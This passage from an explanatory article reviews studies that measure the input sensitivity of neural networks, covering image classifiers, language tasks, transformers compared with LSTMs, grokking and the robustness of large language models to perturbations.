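For the parity and the majority of 5 bits, the target is also the best fit to the noisy data, so the preference can help by steering the network away from memorising individual examples. For the next three targets, a less sensitive function fits the noisy data better than the target does, so the preference and the data both lead the network away from the target. More noisy data would only identify the wrong function more reliably.

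For the threshold function, a preference for low sensitivity should instead pull the network back towards the target, because the noisy data favour a slightly more sensitive function. Peters and colleagues report no training runs on this function, but it would make a sharper test than the trap. The data and the preference push in opposite directions, and the function's noisy error is only 0.2 percentage points above the minimum.

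## Does the measure carry over to images, text and large models?

A bit can be changed in only one way, but a pixel can take many values, and a word has thousands of possible replacements, most of which turn the sentence into nonsense. Anyone who measures sensitivity on images or text must therefore choose how to change the inputs, which inputs to change, and whether to record changes in the predicted label or in the scores that determine it.

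*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measured the sensitivity of thousands of image classifiers. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) compared the sensitivity of 15 language tasks. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues, 2024) tracked sensitivity as networks grew. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the sensitivity of transformers with that of other architectures on images and text. The table shows the choices made in each study.

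| Study | Disturbance | Inputs | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | infinitely small change to the pixels | test images | change in the class probabilities |
| Hahn and colleagues | likely replacements for a group of words | held-out sentences | variance of the output |
| Demyanenko and colleagues | one flipped pixel | random images of −1s and +1s | squared change in the output, divided by its variance |
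| Vasudeva and colleagues | Gaussian noise in one image patch or word vector | training data | whether the predicted label changes |

### What replaces the bit flip

Novak and colleagues use the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every pixel. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If we add a little Gaussian noise of variance ε to one pixel, the expected squared change in the output is ε times the sum of the squared derivatives for that pixel. Summing over all pixels gives ε times the squared norm. The squared norm is therefore a version of total influence that uses derivatives instead of bit flips.

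For text, Hahn and colleagues start from a definition of sensitivity that works for any alphabet. They redraw one word at random, keep the others fixed, take the variance of the output, and add up the variances over all words. With fair bits and outputs of −1 and +1, the variance is 1 if the bit changes the output and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the ordinary sensitivity.

Two further changes adapt the measure to text. First, a language model, XLNet, proposes the replacements, so that the new sentence is still plausible. In a film review that calls a movie gorgeous, witty and seductive, all ten replacements for "gorgeous" left the review positive, so the variance was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "honest", and the variance was 0.58. Second, the measure allows groups of words to be replaced, because changing three adjectives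 can reverse a review when changing any one of them cannot. Block sensitivity is the largest total variance over all ways of dividing the sentence into groups.

Vasudeva and colleagues use the measure closest to normalised sensitivity. They add noise to one token at a time and report the share of cases in which the predicted label changes. For images, a token is a small square patch.

Demyanenko and colleagues keep the inputs on the Hamming cube by feeding an image classifier random images in which each pixel is −1 or +1. They divide the total influence by the variance and call this ratio the Boolean mean dimension. Computing it requires no dataset, and doubling the outputs does not change it. But it describes the network's raw output rather than the label it predicts. A linear function of 784 pixels has a mean dimension of 1, while its sign, with Gaussian weights, has an average sensitivity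 of about 18.

### Sensitivity and test error in image classifiers

Novak and colleagues trained fully connected networks of up to 65 layers on four image datasets. Nearly all the networks they kept, including 2,160 for CIFAR-10, fitted their training data perfectly. On every dataset, networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The pattern also held when two networks differed in only one setting. Using true labels, adding shifted copies of the images, using ReLU neurons and training in small batches each reduced both the gap and the norm.

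Part of this link may come from confidence. In a network with two classes, the derivative of the probability p is p(1−p) times the derivative of the raw output. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a network can lower its Jacobian norm by becoming more certain, without changing any predicted label. Novak and colleagues found that the norm computed from the raw outputs predicted test performance less well. They also found that the norm was many orders of magnitude smaller at some misclassified images than at correctly classified ones, as we would expect when a network is confidently wrong.

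Demyanenko and colleagues studied double descent, in which a network's test error rises to a peak near the size at which the network first fits all its training data, then falls as the network grows further. The Boolean mean dimension peaked at about the same size in a solvable model with random, fixed first-layer weights, in two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, and in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Most of these experiments used false labels for 10% to 20% of the training images, which makes the error peak easier to see. In the solvable model, the peak in mean dimension was clear even without false labels.

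Pretraining a network for longer on random labels, before training it on the true ones, raised both its final test error and its mean dimension.

Test error and mean dimension no longer rise and fall together once the network has a penalty on large weights. With the best penalty for each network size, test error in the solvable model falls steadily as the network grows, but the mean dimension still rises to a peak before falling. A very strong penalty gives a low mean dimension and poor generalisation. Demyanenko and colleagues conclude that "blind minimization" of the mean dimension does not work. A high mean dimension can still be a sign of overfitting.

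### Real inputs and random inputs

Sensitivity on random inputs can differ greatly from sensitivity on real ones. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm along an ellipse in image space that passed through three training digits, and found that it dropped sharply near each digit. It stayed about the same along random ellipses, which pass near no real image. Average sensitivity weights all inputs equally, so on images it would almost entirely reflect behaviour on noise.

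The level of sensitivity depends on the inputs, but this doesn't matter for some comparisons. Demyanenko and colleagues repeated their measurement with Gaussian pixels, with uniformly distributed pixels, and with training images in which they redrew one pixel. Sensitivity peaked at the same network size each time.

Vasudeva and colleagues chose to measure sensitivity on training data because they wanted to know which functions each architecture prefers among those that fit the data. Differences in generalisation could blur that comparison on test data. However, Novak and colleagues found networks to be unusually stable on training data. On the two text datasets, Vasudeva and colleagues repeated the measurement on held-out data and again found transformers less sensitive than LSTMs.

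### Which language tasks are sensitive

Hahn and colleagues measured, as far as possible, the sensitivity of the task rather than of the network learning it. Nobody can write down the true labelling function for sentences, so they used a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the task as a stand-in.

Tasks that classify a short text as positive or negative, or as subjective or objective, had low block sensitivity, mostly below 3. Three tasks that involve reasoning about meaning had the highest values: deciding whether one passage implies another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and what a pronoun refers to (WSC).

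They then compared these values with how much each model improved on always giving the most common label. The correlation between this improvement and block sensitivity was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for a bidirectional LSTM. The balance of the labels predicted little here, although it had explained much in the early experiments on Boolean functions.

The first correlation has a theoretical explanation. If a model averages features of k neighbouring words and passes the result through a smooth function, its block sensitivity is at most a constant times k², however long the text. Such a model therefore cannot represent a highly sensitive task.

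For RoBERTa, the correlation across tasks was −0.05. Pretraining had removed the relation between sensitivity and task difficulty by 2021, so the result is a guide to difficulty only for earlier models. Within the film-review task, RoBERTa still made more mistakes on sensitive sentences, though fewer than the simpler models did.

Hahn and colleagues had people label the altered sentences to check whether using a model's labels had introduced errors. Sensitivities based on human labels correlated with those based on the model's labels at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for RTE. However, an LSTM that performed at chance on RTE had a low sensitivity of about 0.5 on every input. The method therefore needs a model that already solves the task, which limits its use for predicting whether a new task will be hard.

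### Transformers compared with other architectures

Vasudeva and colleagues compared networks with similar training accuracy on the image tasks. For the text tasks, they trained a four-layer RoBERTa and a four-layer LSTM from scratch. The task in both MRPC and QQP is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the sentences in QQP are questions from a website.

| Data | Noise variance | Transformers | Other networks |
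|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.0014 and 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.083, ConvMixer 0.083, DenseNet-121 0.367 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1 | 0.015 | ResNet-18 0.052 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 5 | 0.010 | convolutional 0.045, fully connected 0.051 and 0.056 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 15 | 0.019 | ConvNeXt 0.034 |
| MRPC | 15 | 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP | 15 | 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

The transformers had the lowest sensitivity on every dataset. Of the 64 patches in a CIFAR-10 image, an average of about 5 were ones where noise in that patch alone changed ResNet-18's answer, compared with 0.3 for the more sensitive of the two transformers. ConvMixer also divides images into patches, but it uses convolutions instead of attention and was more sensitive than the transformers, so working with patches does not explain the difference. Changing the transformer's depth or number of attention heads, or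 replacing SGD with Adam, had little effect.

The ImageNet comparison is less well controlled because Vasudeva and colleagues compared a large version of the transformer with a tiny version of ConvNeXt, although they matched the two networks' accuracy at 85%.

These differences are weak evidence of how well the networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 and the least sensitive transformer differed in sensitivity by a factor of about 260 but had similar test accuracies. Novak and colleagues found their correlation among fully connected networks, and it need not hold between architectures.

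The MRPC figure also needs careful interpretation. The transformer trained from scratch changed its answer for only 0.2% of noisy tokens, whereas Hahn and colleagues found that a strong model is highly sensitive on the same task. The numbers are not directly comparable because the disturbances differ. But low sensitivity on a sensitive task can be a sign that the network has not learned it. A network would score close to zero if it gave nearly every pair the same answer, or if it memorised its training pairs and ignored small changes.

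### How the disturbance changes the ranking

Vasudeva and colleagues chose noise over random replacement to stay near the original token. On text, their noise is too strong to keep the vector close. They rescaled each word vector so that its entries had variance of about 1, then added noise of variance 15. The cosine similarity between the original and the noisy vector is then about 1/√16, or 0.25. With variance 4 it is still only about 0.45. On QQP, the architectures ranked in the same order at both noise levels. On CIFAR-10, the transformers were less sensitive at every level from 0.5 to 10, and the gap grew with the noise.

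Spreading the noise over the whole input shrinks the gap in sensitivity between architectures. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was 16 times as sensitive as the small transformer with noise in one patch, but only twice as sensitive with weaker noise in every pixel. On QQP, the ratio fell from 3 to 2.2. Vasudeva and colleagues prefer single-patch noise because it separates the architectures better, but that doesn't show that it better captures what makes a function simple.

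Other disturbances remove the transformers' advantage or reverse it. When Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced words in film reviews with random ones, transformers were no less sensitive than LSTMs. In *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) studied layers with random weights and allowed any bounded change to one word's vector. In a fully connected layer, one word's effect shrinks as the text gets longer, and only changing a fixed fraction of the words has a large effect, whereas in an attention layer one word can have a large effect at any length. They see this as a strength of attention, since language tasks often depend on a single word.

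The results are compatible because they measure different things. Bombari and Mondelli study the layer's output before training and allow the change to be chosen for its effect, while Vasudeva and colleagues count how often random noise changes a final label. The claim that transformers have low sensitivity therefore holds only for a specified type of disturbance.

### Low sensitivity, few inputs or a strong signal

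Functions that depend on few inputs usually have low sensitivity, so a preference for such functions is easy to confuse with a preference for low sensitivity. Vasudeva and colleagues built artificial data to separate the two preferences. Each example was a sequence of 50 tokens with two cues to its label. The sparse cue was a single token type that appeared only with that label. The frequent cue was spread across many token types, with more of the tokens indicating the right label than the wrong one.

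In one setting, the sparse token appeared three times and the majority vote among the frequent tokens was 3 to 2. Replacing one token could change the majority but could not remove all three copies of the sparse token. A function based on the vote had sensitivity 0.29, and one based on the sparse token had sensitivity 0. In another setting, the sparse token appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5. Sensitivity was 0 for the function based on the vote and 0.034 for the one based on the sparse token.

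They trained a one-layer attention model on each setting, then swapped the sparse tokens for those of the opposite label at test time. In the first setting, accuracy fell to zero, so the model had relied on the sparse token. In the second, accuracy stayed high, so the model had relied on the vote. The model learned the less sensitive function both times, even when that function depended on more tokens.

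The experiment rules out a simple preference for few inputs, but both results would also follow if the model relied on whichever cue gave the stronger training signal. In a linear classifier that counts tokens and starts with zero weights, each cue contributes to the score after one gradient step in proportion to how strongly its tokens correlate with the label. In the first setting, the sparse token contributes 4.5 and the vote, spread over 16 token types for each label, contributes 0.03. In the second, the sparse token contributes 0.5 and the vote 1.2. This classifier would fail and succeed on the swapped data in the same settings as the attention model, without any preference for low sensitivity.

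One of the four additional settings is more informative. The vote there was 19 to 13 among 36 types, and the two cues tied after the first step. The model again relied on the vote, the less sensitive choice.

### Robustness and flat minima

Vasudeva and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with added blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions. The transformers were more accurate than the convolutional networks on almost all of them. The architectures differ in more than sensitivity, so to isolate its effect the researchers also changed the sensitivity of a single architecture.

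Two training methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on distorted images, mainly those with noise or blur. One added noisy copies of the images to the training data. The other added a loss term, the squared difference between the network's outputs for an image and for the same image with noise in one random patch.

This is better evidence than a correlation, but it concerns robustness. A network trained with noise should do well on noise, so the smaller gains on other distortions are more interesting. Demyanenko and colleagues found a similar link in networks of different widths. At the width where the mean dimension peaked, it took the fewest random pixel flips to change a correct answer. Neither experiment shows that lowering sensitivity improves accuracy on undisturbed images.

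The added loss term also led to flatter minima. A linear model shows why low sensitivity and flatness might go together. If the output is θ·x, changing the input by Δ changes the output by the same amount as adding (θ·Δ/‖x‖²)x to the weights. But this weight change depends on the input, so low sensitivity and flatness are not the same property even in a linear model.

With random noise in the weights, the average change in the transformer's output fell from 39.2 to 9.0 when training included the extra loss term, but the share of predictions that changed fell only from 53% to 40%. The share of changed predictions is the more reliable measure, because a network can reduce both that term and the change in its output by making all its outputs smaller.

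### Sensitivity before sudden generalisation

Some networks fit their training data early but generalise only much later, and then abruptly, which researchers call grokking. A measure that changes during the long period when test accuracy is flat could reveal progress that accuracy does not show.

Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 and measured sensitivity by adding noise to the vectors that represent the numbers. Training accuracy levelled off at about epoch 500, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Sensitivity fell steadily from epoch 3,000, long before test accuracy rose. The size of the weights hardly changed over the same period.

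A fall in sensitivity is not by itself a reliable sign of generalisation. Sensitivity also fell during the first 500 epochs, while the network was memorising, and then rose until epoch 3,000. It rose and fell once more after the network had generalised. The paper interprets the final change as the network settling on a solution that tolerates noise better.

Whether sensitivity rises or falls as a network learns depends on the target, so one cannot predict the direction without knowing the target. On the parity of 4 out of 40 bits, sensitivity rose to the target's value, as Bhattamishra and colleagues had found. The rise began while accuracy was still at chance, which matches the early fall in stability in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*.

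### Large language models

Many commercial large language models provide only their text output, so outsiders cannot compute derivatives or add noise to the word vectors. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) instead replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in a separate space of word vectors. Because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways, the method samples several answers before and after the replacement and tests whether their meanings differ by more than chance.

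High sensitivity is not always a fault. A model whose output never changed with its context would get the best stability score but be useless. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), adding random noise to the vectors of earlier tokens changed the probability of some later tokens much more than others. The most sensitive tokens seemed more likely to carry information from earlier reasoning steps, while function words such as "At" could have low sensitivity.

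Comparing models is also difficult because different models divide text into different tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families under changes to characters, tokens and words. The two families' average loss per token differed by 0.438 with 5% of tokens replaced at random, and by 0.592 on clean text. Subtracting the clean-text difference gives −0.154, which reverses the ranking. Even the corrected figures are not fully comparable, since the tokens and the model sizes still differ.

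Average sensitivity describes only the effect of random changes, and the same work shows that changes chosen to do harm can lead to a higher loss. When 5% of tokens were replaced, GPT-2 Large had a loss of 4.38 with random replacements and 5.03 with replacements chosen to do harm. At 30%, the losses were 8.35 and 10.68.

*Brittlebench* (2026) measures how much accuracy models lose when someone rewords a prompt, pads it or alters its words. Changes to the surface form reduced accuracy the most. Commercial frontier models had higher average accuracy than open-weight models but lost a comparable number of percentage points, so in this comparison the more capable models were not clearly less sensitive.
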